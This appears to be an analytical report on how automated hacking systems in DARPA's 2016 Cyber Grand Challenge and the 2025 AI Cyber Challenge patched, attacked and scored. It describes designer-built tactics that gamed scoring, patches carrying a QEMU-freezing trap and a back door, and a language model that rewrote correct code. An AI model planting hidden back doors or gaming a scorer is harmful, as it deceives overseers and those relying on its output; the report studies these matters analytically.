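On the scale of the 2016 totals, a working program whose owner landed no exploits earned 200 points in a round if no rival exploited it and 100 if one did. It earned nothing in the round when its owner installed a patch. If nobody was attacking the program yet, even a perfect patch therefore lost 200 points, and it had to prevent two later rounds of attacks, at 100 points each, to make up the loss. If rivals were already exploiting the program every round, the patch lost only 100 points and made them up in the next round.

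A patch that slowed the program had to prevent more rounds of attacks to be worthwhile. Suppose it reduced the availability score to 0.9, so that an unexploited program earned 180 points per round instead of 200. The final's 82 programs stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average. Over 15 rounds, the team would lose 300 points to the slowdown, plus 200 for the round the program was offline. The patch would have to prevent five rounds of attacks to break even.

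DARPA's organisers deliberately penalised patching with a lost round. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain in *House Rules*, their account of designing the scoring, that this gave rivals time to study the new version and reflected how damaging downtime is in practice. The organisers let a patch add up to 5 percent to a program's running time or memory use without further penalty.

This allowance probably explains the 5 percent threshold that, according to Brumley, Mayhem used to choose between a patch and the flawed original. Teams could not calculate the trade-off exactly, because DARPA did not publish the formula for larger slowdowns before the final.

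### Shellphish's decision to patch everything

In the months before the final, Team Shellphish considered four rules for when Mechanical Phish should patch a program. The first was never to patch, which would avoid both downtime and broken programs. The second was to patch a program once a rival had exploited it. The team considered this ideal but too hard, because the organisers reported only that a program had crashed, which did not necessarily mean that an exploit had worked. The third was to patch a program right after Mechanical Phish used its own exploit against it, in case rivals copied the attack from the network traffic. The fourth was to patch everything.

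The team chose to patch everything, after what it calls "fast-and-loose calculations". It assumed that the finalists would exploit about 70 percent of the programs, because systems had crashed about that share in the qualifier and Mechanical Phish was then exploiting a similar share of DARPA's sample programs. An early patch would protect a program for about 14 rounds. If attackers exploited 70 percent of the programs throughout that time, patching would save an average of 980 points per program and lose 200.

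The finalists exploited far fewer programs than that. Rivals exploited Jima's programs most often, but even Jima lost flags on only 18 of the 82. If each program is counted once per round, fuzyll's total for an idle entrant implies that exploits succeeded in 259 of the 1,422 cases, or 18 percent. The qualifier was a poor guide to the final partly because it required only a crash, while the final required a working exploit.

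Mechanical Phish lost about 17,000 points in the rounds its patches took programs offline, and Shellphish concluded that patching everything was "unequivocally the wrong choice". But the 70 percent estimate does not explain the whole loss. Taking 78 programs offline once each would have lost it 15,600 points at the basic rate, while perfect, immediate patches could have saved up to 25,900. The real patches saved much less, because rivals still exploited Mechanical Phish's programs 68 times and some of the 259 cases were its own attacks on others. It also replaced some programs more than once, and 17 of its patches broke a program or slowed it too much.

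Mechanical Phish lost more points when it withdrew patches en masse after round 39, which Shellphish blame on bad measurements. Over the next three rounds it earned 3,808 points, 4,892 fewer than the 8,700 an idle entrant would have earned. It finished 4,048 points below the idle total, so without those three rounds it would probably have done slightly better than an idle entrant.

### How far to trust the simulated scores

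Shellphish recalculated the final to see how other strategies would have done.

| Mechanical Phish's strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch only after attacking (simulated) | 271,506 | 1st |
| Attack but never patch (simulated) | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Do nothing (simulated) | 255,678 | 3rd |
| Attack and patch everything (actual) | 254,452 | 3rd |

By these figures, attacking added 11,387 points to the score of a system that never patched, and patching everything then subtracted 12,613. Mechanical Phish captured more flags than any rival, but its patches cancelled out all the points it gained by attacking.

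For the simulation without patches, Shellphish assumed that once anyone had exploited a program, Mechanical Phish's copy would suffer the same attack in every later round. Real attacks sometimes stopped, so this assumption could underestimate the unpatched system's score. The simulation could also overestimate the score, because a rival might have held back an exploit that only an unpatched Mechanical Phish would have been open to, all its opponents having patched the program. Shellphish think this was rare, because Mayhem patched only ten programs and so was nearly always an unpatched target.

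Both calculations assume that rivals who could exploit a program did exploit Mayhem's copy. Mayhem's breakdown tested this in practice, and the assumption held, since Mayhem's scores matched fuzyll's idle figures exactly from round 71 to round 94.

The weaker assumption is that the other teams' scores would have stayed the same. If Mechanical Phish had left more programs unpatched, rivals could have captured more flags from it, each worth up to 33 points. In the simulation, Mechanical Phish beat Mayhem by 1,464 points when it patched only after attacking, so Mayhem would have needed 44 more flags to win. By round 49, Mayhem had exploited ten programs and Mechanical Phish only six, so Mayhem could have attacked several programs that this strategy left unpatched. Mechanical Phish's second place looks safer. If it had never patched, Xandra would have needed 151 more flags to overtake it, and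 Xandra captured only 214 in the whole game.

A lead of 1,464 points is about half a percent of the total, less than the error in DARPA's measurements. In the first round after a program arrived, when no team could yet have changed it, the average availability score ranged from 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish to 0.9985 for Jima. Shellphish also picked the winning rule after seeing the results. The simulation is good evidence that Mechanical Phish patched too much, but not that the team could have known which rule would win.

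### How Mayhem won while it was silent

The table compares each finalist with fuzyll's idle entrant and adds Shellphish's counts of successful attacks. The last column counts each exploited program once per round.

| System | Points above or below idle | Flags captured | Times exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | +11,542 | 187 | 160 |
| Xandra | +3,536 | 214 | 61 |
| Mechanical Phish | −4,048 | 402 | 68 |
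| Rubeus | −6,741 | 265 | 87 |
| Galactica | −10,966 | 392 | 104 |
| Jima | −12,063 | 22 | 189 |
| Crspy | −22,252 | 210 | 127 |

Mayhem, the winner, captured fewer flags than any system except Jima, and only Jima was exploited more often. Mayhem had gained its whole advantage over an idle entrant by the end of round 29, when it was 11,701 points ahead, and it finished 11,542 ahead. From round 50 onwards it did almost nothing and earned 125,028 points. Mechanical Phish captured nearly 200 flags in those rounds but earned 122,908 points.

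Mayhem's restraint about patching probably helped, but the figures can't show how much, because its low number of patches was partly a result of the breakdown. Xandra, which played all day, is better evidence that a system could gain from restraint. Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues report that it came only fourth in attacking, so its result depended on defence. Shellphish guess that Xandra patched only after detecting attacks, which was the rule they had considered ideal.

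An idle entrant could do so well because DARPA had changed the scoring after the qualifier, where an unpatched program earned nothing. Price and colleagues dropped the qualifier's prepared attacks for the final. They expected systems to keep changing their programs, and a prepared attack would probably fail after the first change. Only the finalists' own exploits could then lower a security score, so leaving a program alone guaranteed 100 or 200 points a round.

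fuzyll also traces the idle entrant's high score to the missing prepared attacks, but still considers the design sound and blames the systems, which found too few flaws to punish anyone for doing nothing. Both explanations are right. With stronger attackers, the same rules would have made idleness expensive and Shellphish's strategy might have worked.

The idle total may even be slightly low, because fuzyll assumed that the idle entrant would face attacks from all seven finalists. An entrant that had taken one finalist's place would have faced only six.

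### Attack at once or wait?

Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, attacked as soon and as often as it could, a rule the team called "Total War". If it had an exploit ready by a program's second round, it delayed its patch by one round so that the exploit could run first. The only reason the team saw to hold back was that a victim might copy the exploit and use it against others. But Mechanical Phish could not tell reliably whether a rival already had its own exploit, so the team decided that waiting had no clear benefit.

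*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) used game theory to study this choice. Several builders of Mechanical Phish worked on it, as did Brumley, whose company built Mayhem. The model has two players and one flaw. In each round, a player who knows about the flaw can attack, release a patch or save the flaw for later, without knowing whether the opponent has found it too. Attacking is risky because the victim may capture and reuse the exploit, and patching is risky because the opponent can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions.

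Bao and colleagues use the model to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. In an earlier model, at least one player should always attack. Bao and colleagues give a counterexample in which one player has more to lose from attacks and the opponent can reuse 90 percent of the exploits it receives. Both players then do best to patch and never attack. When the researchers removed the ability to reuse exploits, both players attacked. When they made one player take twice as long to patch, the other attacked. In another example, the best plan was to release a patch and attack two rounds later, before the slower opponent had finished installing it.

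The researchers then applied the model to Mechanical Phish in the 2016 final. They treated each program as a separate game and combined the six rivals into one opponent. In one test, they estimated the players' abilities from the first 80 rounds and applied the resulting strategy to 11 programs in the last rounds. Mechanical Phish's score on those programs rose from 38,599 to 40,733, with gains on five and no losses.

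In a second test, they used only the first 15 rounds for their estimates and simulated the whole game. The simulation finished in second place with 268,543 points, 14,091 more than Mechanical Phish actually earned. Part of the gain came from withdrawing patches once the scores showed how many points the patches lost.

This is a more realistic test than Shellphish's, which relied on hindsight, because a system could have made the estimates during the final. However, never patching, a much simpler rule, scored only 1,478 points less (267,065) in Shellphish's simulation, and the two methods differ enough that this gap may mean nothing. Bao and colleagues also kept the rivals' actions fixed, although an equilibrium is meant to account for opponents' responses. They left for later work how much the best strategy changes when the estimates are wrong. Bao (2018) continued the research in a dissertation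 that treats Mayhem and Mechanical Phish as players and studies how real systems could carry out the model's moves.

The finalists may also have exploited each other's patches less than in the model. Every system could download its rivals' patched programs, but Shellphish considered it too dangerous to analyse them closely, because teams could add code that crashed or overloaded an analysis tool. Shellphish knew of no team that had tried it.

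DARPA's organisers also misjudged how teams would respond to the scoring. They expected teams to rely for much of their defence on network filters, which block suspicious traffic before it reaches a program, so they counted any delay from a filter against the program's availability. Most teams avoided filters altogether, some because they could not estimate the penalty. One team used the same measurement against its rivals. According to Price and colleagues, its exploits put the victim's program into an endless loop to slow the rival's services.

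### Patching without a proof in 2025

In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams had to decide whether their systems should submit a patch for a suspected flaw that they had never triggered. A correct guess could earn up to 6 points, but a wrong one lowered the accuracy multiplier for the whole challenge.

One or two wrong guesses lowered a score very little. Suppose a system had immediately proved one flaw, patched it and linked the proof to the patch, earning 12 points from three accurate submissions. If it had then submitted wrong patches, its score under the scoring formula would have changed as follows.

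| Wrong patches added | Multiplier | Points kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 11.95 |
| 2 | 0.974 | 11.69 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 7.80 |
| 20 | 0.428 | 5.14 |

A correct guess 45 minutes into a six-hour challenge was worth about 5.6 points, so making two guesses was worthwhile if there was a 5 percent chance that one of them was right. On a challenge where a system had found nothing, a wrong guess carried no penalty, because there were no points to reduce. But a team could not safely send ten or twenty guessed patches, because the rules of AIxCC (2025) also listed gaming the scoring algorithm among the reasons for disqualification.

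Theori took the risk of submitting patches without proofs, but limited it. Theori explains that RoboDuck saved time by starting on a patch while it searched for a proof. According to Zhang and colleagues, it waited at least 45 minutes before submitting a patch without a proof, and did so only if its patches with proofs had been succeeding. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison based on interviews conducted before the results came out, adds that RoboDuck could submit up to two patches without proofs for every confirmed patch. FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed to submit patches without proofs, and Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

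Atlantis could also patch without a proof, but Team Atlanta turned this ability off. The team debated the choice at length and tested it on its own set of practice flaws.

RoboDuck had 227.0 points before penalties and Buttercup had 220.0. The accuracy multiplier reduced RoboDuck's score by 16.3 points and Buttercup's by only 0.6, which left RoboDuck 8.7 points behind. The evidence that the gamble lost Theori second place is weak, because many of RoboDuck's invalid patches were probably duplicates, and a duplicate of a patch with a proof lowered RoboDuck's accuracy as much as a bad guess did.

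The guesses also earned points. Team Atlanta credits RoboDuck with three correct patches that it submitted without proofs. If all three scored, they were worth between 9 and about 17 points, depending on when RoboDuck submitted them. Without them, it would have had at most 218 points even with no penalty, less than Buttercup's final 219.4. Theori might therefore have kept second place by removing duplicates, but probably not by refusing to guess.

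Atlantis's lead came from finding and repairing more flaws than the other systems, and from running until the end. Team Atlanta calls its conservative strategy "decisive", and the strategy did keep Atlantis's penalty down to 0.4 points. But Atlantis had 393.2 points before penalties, and would still have won if it had lost 40 percent of them.

Buttercup's caution lowered its score on the report checks. Buttercup and Atlantis confirmed a warning only if it matched a proof they had found, so they could not identify false warnings. Buttercup answered one of the 13 warnings and earned 1 point. BugBuster used a language model to judge each warning, got ten right and earned 9.7 points.

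The 2025 systems did not attack each other, but a team's result could depend on its rivals' tactics because the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs. According to Trail of Bits, Buttercup tested its proofs against existing patches and submitted ones that might defeat other teams' patches. Buttercup could lose about a point for an extra proof, while a rival whose patch failed could lose up to 6 points and some accuracy. Nobody has published a count of the patches that failed this way.

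FuzzingBrain also submitted patches without proofs, and its 13.5-point penalty was almost as large as RoboDuck's. It finished fourth, 57 points behind RoboDuck and 18 ahead of Artiphishell, so it would have come fourth even without the penalty.

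## Did any system do something its designers had not foreseen?

Systems in both contests surprised the people who built them. They exploited flaws that nobody had planted and repaired flaws they had never triggered. One system's patches froze the organisers' display. But neither the builders' accounts of the 2016 contest nor Zhang and colleagues' study of the 2025 final describes a system that invented its own strategy.

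The surprises arose in three ways. Sometimes people wrote a rule and misjudged its effect, and sometimes they programmed a search that found something they didn't know was there. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a language model could also choose its own steps towards a goal, so its designers could not read those steps beforehand.

### Rules with surprising effects

Shellphish misjudged its rule to patch everything. The team knew exactly what Mechanical Phish would do but was wrong about the result. The clean-exit patches in the 2015 qualifier look stranger but were less surprising, because people had deliberately programmed them to exploit the scoring.

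A trap in Mechanical Phish's patches froze a system that its designers had not targeted. The team, Shellphish, wanted to stop rivals from analysing its patched programs, and had found a bug in QEMU, a widely used program that imitates a processor. Under certain conditions, one instruction made QEMU freeze, so Mechanical Phish added that instruction to its patches. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that the organisers' own display system then froze while showing an attempted exploit against one of the patched programs.

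Mechanical Phish's patches also contained a back door. If a rival had copied one of the patched programs to defend itself, Mechanical Phish could easily have exploited the copy. People had written the back door weeks or months before the final, though its use could have looked like something the system had devised during the contest.

### The crackaddr flaw

The most celebrated discovery of the 2016 final was a flaw that the organisers had planted. Cromulence, a company that wrote some of the challenges, had recreated a bug called crackaddr from Sendmail, an email server first released in 1983. Cromulence's *Challenge Information* explains that the researcher Thomas Dullien used crackaddr in 2011 to show what automatic analysis tools could not detect. Some tools later found the flaw in a simplified version that he wrote, but not in the original.

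The crackaddr function copied an email address into a limited space in memory and kept a marker at the last place where it was safe to write. An opening bracket was supposed to move the marker back, to reserve room for the closing bracket, and the closing bracket was supposed to move it forward again. In some cases the function did not move the marker back, so each such pair of brackets moved it further forward, until the function could write past the end of the space.

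This is hard for an analysis tool because the marker's position depends on every bracket read so far, and the number of possible cases soon becomes unmanageable. A patch that limited address length would not have been acceptable either, because the program had to handle long, harmless addresses.

The program was in play from round 33 to round 47. Mechanical Phish first exploited it in round 46, about 75 minutes after the program appeared, against four rivals, and did so against five in round 47. Under the scoring formula, those nine flags were worth about 300 of Mechanical Phish's 254,452 points.

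Kerner's *DARPA's Machine Challenge Solves CrackAddr Puzzle* credits Mayhem with this feat, but the official record shows that Mayhem attacked all six rivals in each of 14 rounds and failed all 84 times. Some of those attempts may have been fake exploits, which its builders had programmed it to send as a distraction. TechBeacon correctly names Mechanical Phish as the only system to succeed.

A commentator at the final called the flaw "the Everest of program analysis", according to Communications of the ACM, and DARPA's Mike Walker considered the result the most notable of the contest. Yet Mechanical Phish's designers had prescribed its entire general method. Like Mayhem, it combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, and it then tried a fixed list of exploitation techniques on each crash.

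Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that they were surprised that their exploitation system was the most effective in the final. They had specified how it would search but could not predict which programs it would exploit.

### Unplanned flaws in 2016

This kind of search does not depend on which flaw the organisers planted, so it can just as easily find another one. In a message reproduced in *Re* (Auto, 2017), Chris Eagle counted 20 programs in the final in which a system had proved a flaw. At least five had flaws that their authors had not intended. Eagle stressed that he was not speaking for DARPA, and he did not name the programs.

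Most of the flaws found in the final were stack overflows, a familiar type in which a program writes too much data into a space next to its own control information. Eagle thought only one successful exploit had corrupted the heap, the memory a program reserves as it runs. Every challenge managed its heap with custom code that the teams had never seen. The unplanned flaws were therefore probably new examples of known weaknesses and did not require a new kind of attack.

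Xandra exposed a bug unknown to DARPA, according to TechBeacon and GrammaTech, which helped build the system. Communications of the ACM reports that the machines also defended themselves against unplanned flaws. A system with general hardening could do this without detecting the flaw.

A successful exploit doesn't always show which flaw a system used. Another of Cromulence's programs reproduced a Windows bug that let an attacker run code as soon as a user opened a folder containing a malicious shortcut. The company rated its version hard to find because an attack had to pass several checks in a row. Mayhem exploited the program from round 9, less than an hour into the final. Cromulence does not say whether Mayhem passed all those checks or found an easier way in.

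Mechanical Phish produced another surprise at the DEF CON tournament, where it played alongside Shellphish's human members. It used their interactions with a program as starting inputs for its own search, and these inputs often led it deep into the code. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from Mechanical Phish building on human input.

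### Did any machine answer an attack within minutes?

Under the rules of the 2016 final, a system that detected an attack could have had an exploit running against its attacker in about six minutes, or a patch running in about 12. Rounds lasted just under six minutes on average, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's times. Team Shellphish explain that an exploit took effect one round after a system submitted it, and a patch two rounds after.

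Mechanical Phish could respond to its rivals in two ways. It could feed their recorded exploits into its own search, although a bug stopped this after round 15. It also ran a quick analysis of rivals' patched programs and could correct the memory addresses in an exploit if a simple patch had only moved them. Team Shellphish programmed both responses and gives no example of either working in a particular round.

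The official record shows that Mechanical Phish exploited Crspy's copy of the crackaddr program in round 46, and that the same attack failed against a patched version in round 47. If a patch took two rounds to take effect, Crspy must have submitted this one by round 45, before the first successful attack, so it was not the fast reply it appears to be.

In the program based on the Windows bug, some systems did not respond to attacks at all. Crspy, Mechanical Phish and Xandra had defences in place by round 6, three rounds before Mayhem's first success. Galactica and Jima had none, and Mayhem exploited both in every round from 9 to 19, a period of more than an hour. Shellphish guessed that Xandra patched in response to attacks, and it may have, but neither of these two records shows a system responding to a rival within minutes.

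### SQLite and the zero-days of 2025

In the 2024 semifinal, Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, found and patched a real bug in the database SQLite3. The team had not known that SQLite3 would be one of the projects, so it could not have prepared Atlantis for that code. The team credits Atlantis with six real bugs, three in C or C++ and three in Java. These include the SQLite3 bug, so five would come from the final.

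The organisers of the final had foreseen that systems might find real flaws, though not which ones. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted flaw and served only as places to look for zero-days. All seven systems found at least one, including Lacrosse, which scored under 10 points in total.

Some of the builders were less prepared for their systems to find real flaws. Tyler Nighswander of Theori says on DARPA's podcast that his team had been fairly confident of finding planted flaws. He says the "most exciting and surprising thing" was that when they ran RoboDuck on some of the challenges, it also found real security bugs that the software's maintainers did not know about. The surprise was how well the system worked, since it was looking for flaws as its builders intended and did not distinguish between planted and real ones.

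### Repairs without a proof

Three systems in the 2025 final repaired flaws in the network tool shadowsocks-libev that they had not proved existed. Two of the three could not start on a patch without a proof of a flaw. Zhang and colleagues explain that the five planted flaws were the same mistake at different places in one long function, so once a system had a proof of one, its patch could correct the others too.

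Atlantis repaired "true", "false" and "null" although it had a proof only for "true", which appears to be one of these cases. The organisers tested patches against every team's proofs, so a system could receive credit for repairing a flaw that only its rivals had triggered.

A system needed a proof before it would write a patch, but this requirement did not limit how much code the language model then changed. This helped in shadowsocks-libev, because a programmer who noticed the mistake would want to correct it everywhere. A model with the same freedom can also change correct code, as one did in the laboratory when it rewrote harmless links in Commons Compress.

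### How much freedom the language models had

The table summarises what each team let its models decide. It draws on Zhang and colleagues and on Trail of Bits, whose comparison was a best guess based on interviews.

| System | What the models could decide | What people had fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Buttercup | How to carry out small, separate tasks | The order of the tasks |
| BugBuster | Starting inputs, the content of patches, whether a warning was real | Ordinary fuzzing as the way to find flaws |
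| Lacrosse | Which code looked suspicious, how to patch it | A central program that assigned tasks |
| Artiphishell | Input formats, triggering inputs, patches | A platform that started 53 components when needed |
| Atlantis | In some modules, where to look in the code and what input to build | Separate modules, no patch without a proof |
| FuzzingBrain | Where a flaw might be and how to trigger it | 23 strategies, each in its own script |
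| RoboDuck | How to investigate, trigger and repair a suspected flaw | The overall workflow and limits on unproven patches |

Buttercup's designers used their own expertise to divide each challenge into well-defined tasks. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they believed a mid-tier model was enough for a small task. But they let a model make one important decision, which was where a flaw might be. Buttercup's agent decided this while trying to trigger a flaw, whereas most of the other systems first listed suspected flaws.

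RoboDuck was at the other end of the range. Conventional tools and models produced a long list of suspected flaws, and agents then decided which were real and tried to trigger them. An agent writing a patch could call a second agent to answer questions about the code. Zhang and colleagues say the system was built to maximise the models' autonomy, but Trail of Bits reports that RoboDuck's agents followed the steps of a human analyst and were "constrained to prevent the AI from wandering". Both descriptions can be true if the agents could choose how to carry out each step but could not change the overall sequence of steps.

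Team Atlanta gave the models in its system three levels of freedom. At the lowest level, a model helped a conventional tool, for example by producing inputs for a fuzzer. At the middle level, it made suggestions that the rest of the system treated as hints, so a wrong guess only wasted time. At the highest level, an agent explored the code by itself and built an input to trigger a flaw.

Giving models more freedom may have helped systems find flaws. Nearly all the planted Java flaws arrived in the first two phases, when most systems were still running, so Zhang and colleagues consider the Java scores a fairer comparison than the totals. The two systems that relied most on models, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, earned the most points for Java proofs, with 31.6 and 29.7, ahead of Atlantis with 27.0 and Buttercup with 21.3. But Atlantis failed on the two POI challenges and got nothing from them,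 and a few more proofs could have put it first.

The systems also found 22 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing did not expose in laboratory tests. Zhang and colleagues mostly credit language models. Triggering some of the flaws required a valid spreadsheet or a PDF containing a form. Others were behind a check that random changes to an input would almost never pass, such as one that decoded a disguised file path. A model could read the code, work out what the check required and write a script to produce a suitable input.

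The designers could not have listed those steps beforehand because the steps depended on code they had never seen. But they knew that an input would count as a proof only if it crashed the program. Team Atlanta argues that combining many agents works only when a test like this can show whether they are right. The test for patches was much weaker, so unexpected changes to a program could pass it.

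Models also failed in ways that a fixed program would not. Every system missed two flaws in curl, a tool for transferring data, that could be reached only with an input that had gone through encryption or a similar calculation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to repeated hallucination and suggest that models need separate tools to check such calculations.

### Reports of odd behaviour by the models

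Team Atlanta compares language models to Jack-Jack, the baby in the film *The Incredibles* whose parents don't understand his many powers. While developing its system, the team found that promising a model a $200 tip produced longer and more detailed answers. It also found that a small model, GPT-4o-mini, often did better on the team's tasks than larger ones, including reasoning models. The team guesses that the larger models overthought simple repairs, but it doesn't present a test of this.

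Models and prompting techniques changed so fast that Team Atlanta could not evaluate every new claim. It tested Atlantis every day on the team's own set of flaws and watched for sudden changes in performance. Team Atlanta says Shellphish built an agent for the same purpose. It also recalls a Shellphish member saying in an interview that they had to "babysit" their models, but gives no example of what went wrong.

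Theori's Nighswander was surprised by the real bugs that RoboDuck found, not by how its agents behaved. In its remark about wandering, Trail of Bits described a precaution and did not report that any agent had wandered. None of these accounts includes a trace, the step-by-step record of what an agent read, wrote and did. They support the general claim that models were hard to predict, but they don't document a particular unexpected decision in the final.

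### Did any system invent a strategy?

TechBeacon came closest to claiming that a system did something its designers had not foreseen. It suggested that Mayhem may have stopped sending anything in 2016 because it had concluded that patching and being hacked were too risky. The builders' account rules this out, because they had programmed Mayhem to send something in every round. TechBeacon also reported that Shellphish let Mechanical Phish make its own decisions, but a few hours before the start, the team had chosen the rule that it would patch everything.

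People also designed the most cunning tactics of 2025. Trail of Bits built Buttercup to submit extra proofs that might defeat its rivals' patches, and Theori set the number of unproven patches that RoboDuck could submit. Models did judge some things that affected the score, such as whether a warning was real or a patch was good enough, but the designers had given them these tasks.

The evidence that the systems did not invent strategies is stronger for 2016 than for 2025. Mayhem and Mechanical Phish chose among actions that their builders had listed, and the builders have explained the rules for choosing. A language model working on a flaw in 2025 could have tried a plan that nobody had thought of, and Zhang and colleagues might have missed it because their logs were incomplete.

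## Did tests and rehearsals predict what happened, and could it be explained afterwards?

Rehearsals in both contests mostly caught faults that appeared quickly. The 2016 practice games were too short to show how a system would behave after running for hours, and at least one team was still adding components after the last practice round of 2025. After the finals, investigators could usually establish what a system had submitted, but they often could not explain why.

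### Half an hour of practice for a nine-hour final

In the months before the 2016 final, DARPA ran a "sparring partner", a practice server that connected to a team's system and started a game. According to Team Shellphish, it connected at random times and without warning. DARPA had only one, so the teams took turns. A session generally lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds, while the final lasted more than nine hours.

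The sessions helped Shellphish a great deal to debug how Mechanical Phish exchanged data with the organisers' interface. Such faults tend to appear as soon as a system sends its first submission. But the team was rarely ready when a session began.

Other faults took more than five rounds to appear. The bug that cut Mechanical Phish off from new network traffic took effect only after round 15. The rules of the final also kept every program in play for at least ten rounds, so in a five-round game under the same rules, a system would never have had to clear away work on programs that had left play. A patch submitted in the first round would have run for only three rounds.

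Overload can also build up too slowly for a short test to reveal it. Suppose a system produces 100 results a minute and its database can store only 98 of them in that time. After half an hour, 60 results are waiting and a new one waits about 37 seconds, which is easy to miss. After nine hours, 1,080 are waiting and the delay is 11 minutes, or about two rounds. Every submission would then arrive after its round had ended. Mayhem's builders suspect this happened to their system.

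The teams could have simulated longer games themselves, but ForAllSecure, for one, had not run any that were long enough.

### Why teams could not predict their patches' scores

Shellphish used the practice games mostly to compare DARPA's measurements of their patches with their own estimates. A patched program's availability score was the lower of two numbers, one for how well it still worked and one for its performance. Overhead (extra running time or memory) of up to 5 percent carried no penalty. DARPA had not published its formula for penalising overhead above that level, and the team presume that DARPA wanted to stop competitors from gaming the score. The practice games gave Shellphish only a vague idea of the formula, but they used that idea to adjust their patching techniques.

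Knowing the formula would not have been enough, because running time and memory use were hard to measure. Shellphish's own measurements were so unreliable that Mechanical Phish deployed its patches during the final and waited for DARPA's figures. Trail of Bits had the same problem in the 2015 qualifier, where its patches were much slower than it had measured.

DARPA's measurements also varied. Even identical, unpatched programs received slightly different average scores from team to team. Increases of up to 5 percent carried no penalty, so an unchanged program could lose points only if the equipment recorded a larger increase or a failed functional test. Some individual errors must therefore have been much larger than the averages suggest.

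Programs also affected each other's measurements. Team Shellphish write that nobody could measure the overhead of a network filter before the final, and that filters for one program then changed the measured overhead of others. Only two teams used filters. A test of a single patch can't predict this interference, however accurate it is, because the cause is in another program. Shellphish blame interference for Mechanical Phish's mass withdrawal of patches after round 39.

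### Three practice rounds in 2025

The AI Cyber Challenge gave its teams far more practice, in three unscored rounds. Each lasted several days and used a separate set of challenges under conditions much like those of the final. lkmidas, who tested BugBuster, describes what went wrong with it in each round.

The first round was much larger than any test the team had run. BugBuster's main fuzzers stopped halfway because they had collected so many inputs that compressing and decompressing them took too long. The fuzzers also produced crashes faster than the system could sort them. Another fault, unrelated to scale, occurred because a challenge contained code in a newer version of C that BugBuster's analysis tool could not compile. After upgrading the tool, the team had to find a new way to work out which functions call which others.

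To keep the collection of inputs small, the team added a component that discarded redundant ones. In the second round, which was even larger, this component was too slow, and the team had to write a new algorithm for it. The software that carried messages between BugBuster's components also crashed under the load. The team kept it but changed the components to handle its errors better. A repair that worked at one scale could therefore fail at the next, and the final was larger still.

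The team had a nearly complete system after the third round, but then added the two components for handling duplicate patches. Neither went through a practice round, and one of them may have contained the submission bug that later lost BugBuster most of its patch points.

The rounds also could not expose a fault that only a particular project would trigger. In the final, Wireshark's enormous builds may have stopped Buttercup and RoboDuck by filling their disks. A rehearsal would have revealed that weakness only if it had included a project of similar size or run long enough for smaller builds to fill the disks.

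The BugBuster team's own tests had a similar gap. The team collected more than 200 known bugs from over 80 projects, but could use only about 80 bugs from 40 projects. Some of the others did not build with the contest's modified tools, and some built only with source code bundled with the testing service. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it made the test set easier than the final, because projects with unusual builds were among those that caused trouble there.

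Faults that stopped a component were the easiest to notice. lkmidas often could not tell when a component was only performing badly, for example because of a wrong setting, so such faults could go unnoticed for a long time. Artiphishell's incorrect model budget in the final was one such fault. Earlier in BugBuster's development, serious breakdowns were also so frequent that the team barely had time to measure how many flaws the system could find.

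lkmidas envied Trail of Bits, which ran a complete task through Buttercup every time someone changed the code. This is a good way to catch a change that breaks the system. It is much less likely to catch a disk that fills up over several days, and Buttercup still stopped scoring after phase three.

### What the laboratory comparison measured

When a system missed a flaw in the 2025 final, the flaw might have been too hard for it, or the system might have been broken at the time. Zhang and colleagues could not tell which from the contest data, so they tested the flaws on their own.

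Ordinary fuzzers ran three times on each harness that could reach a planted flaw, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours each time. A flaw counted as found if any run exposed it. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java, or 34 of 63 overall. Java inputs often had to follow strict formats such as XML. Many of the Java flaws also made a program run too long or use too much memory, which fuzzers handle badly, and the standard starting inputs for Java were poorer.

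The two patching agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, together repaired 36 flaws. The model behind both was trained on data up to October 2024, before the organisers created the final's challenges, so it could not have memorised the answers.

The table compares these results with the combined results of the seven competing systems. It uses the study's counts and the official totals of 54 flaws found and 43 patched.

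| Laboratory result | At least one system succeeded | Every system failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing found the flaw | 32 | 2 |
| Fuzzing did not find it | 22 | 7 |
| An agent repaired the flaw | 27 | 9 |
| Neither agent repaired it | 16 | 11 |

As a group, the systems missed only two of the flaws that plain fuzzing could find, but individual systems missed many more, often because they had stopped or could not handle an unusual build. The nine missed repairs are harder to excuse, since most systems had patching agents comparable to the two in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some systems never found a proof to start from, others had too many to process at once, and outages prevented other repairs.

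The laboratory results measure how difficult the flaws were, but they don't predict how a complete system would perform, because the researchers had removed most of the work that made the systems unreliable, such as dividing machines between challenges and recognising duplicates. A competing system would have needed 752 cores to give 16 to every harness in a single Wireshark challenge.

Combining three runs also makes a technique look more dependable than it is. Fuzzing with a 50 percent chance of finding a particular flaw in one run would find it at least once in three runs 87.5 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues treat the combined result as a lower bound on what such techniques can solve. That is sensible, because longer runs or better starting inputs might expose more flaws. But a contest system got only one attempt, so the combined figure overstates its chance of finding a flaw.

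### Why causes were hard to recover

Both finals left good records of what the systems submitted. The 2016 score data were detailed enough for fuzyll to work out what an idle entrant would have earned, and the 2025 database holds the submissions and their results. Much less survives about what happened inside the systems. In 2025, the organisers collected logs mainly to monitor and score the contest as it ran. Even their counts of the text exchanged between the systems and language models are incomplete, so Zhang and colleagues treat them as minimums.

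The source code provides some of the missing information. At least two security experts read each finalist's code for the study, and where the code contradicted a team's description, the researchers trusted the code. Reading code can show what a system was able to do, but not which abilities it used at a given moment.

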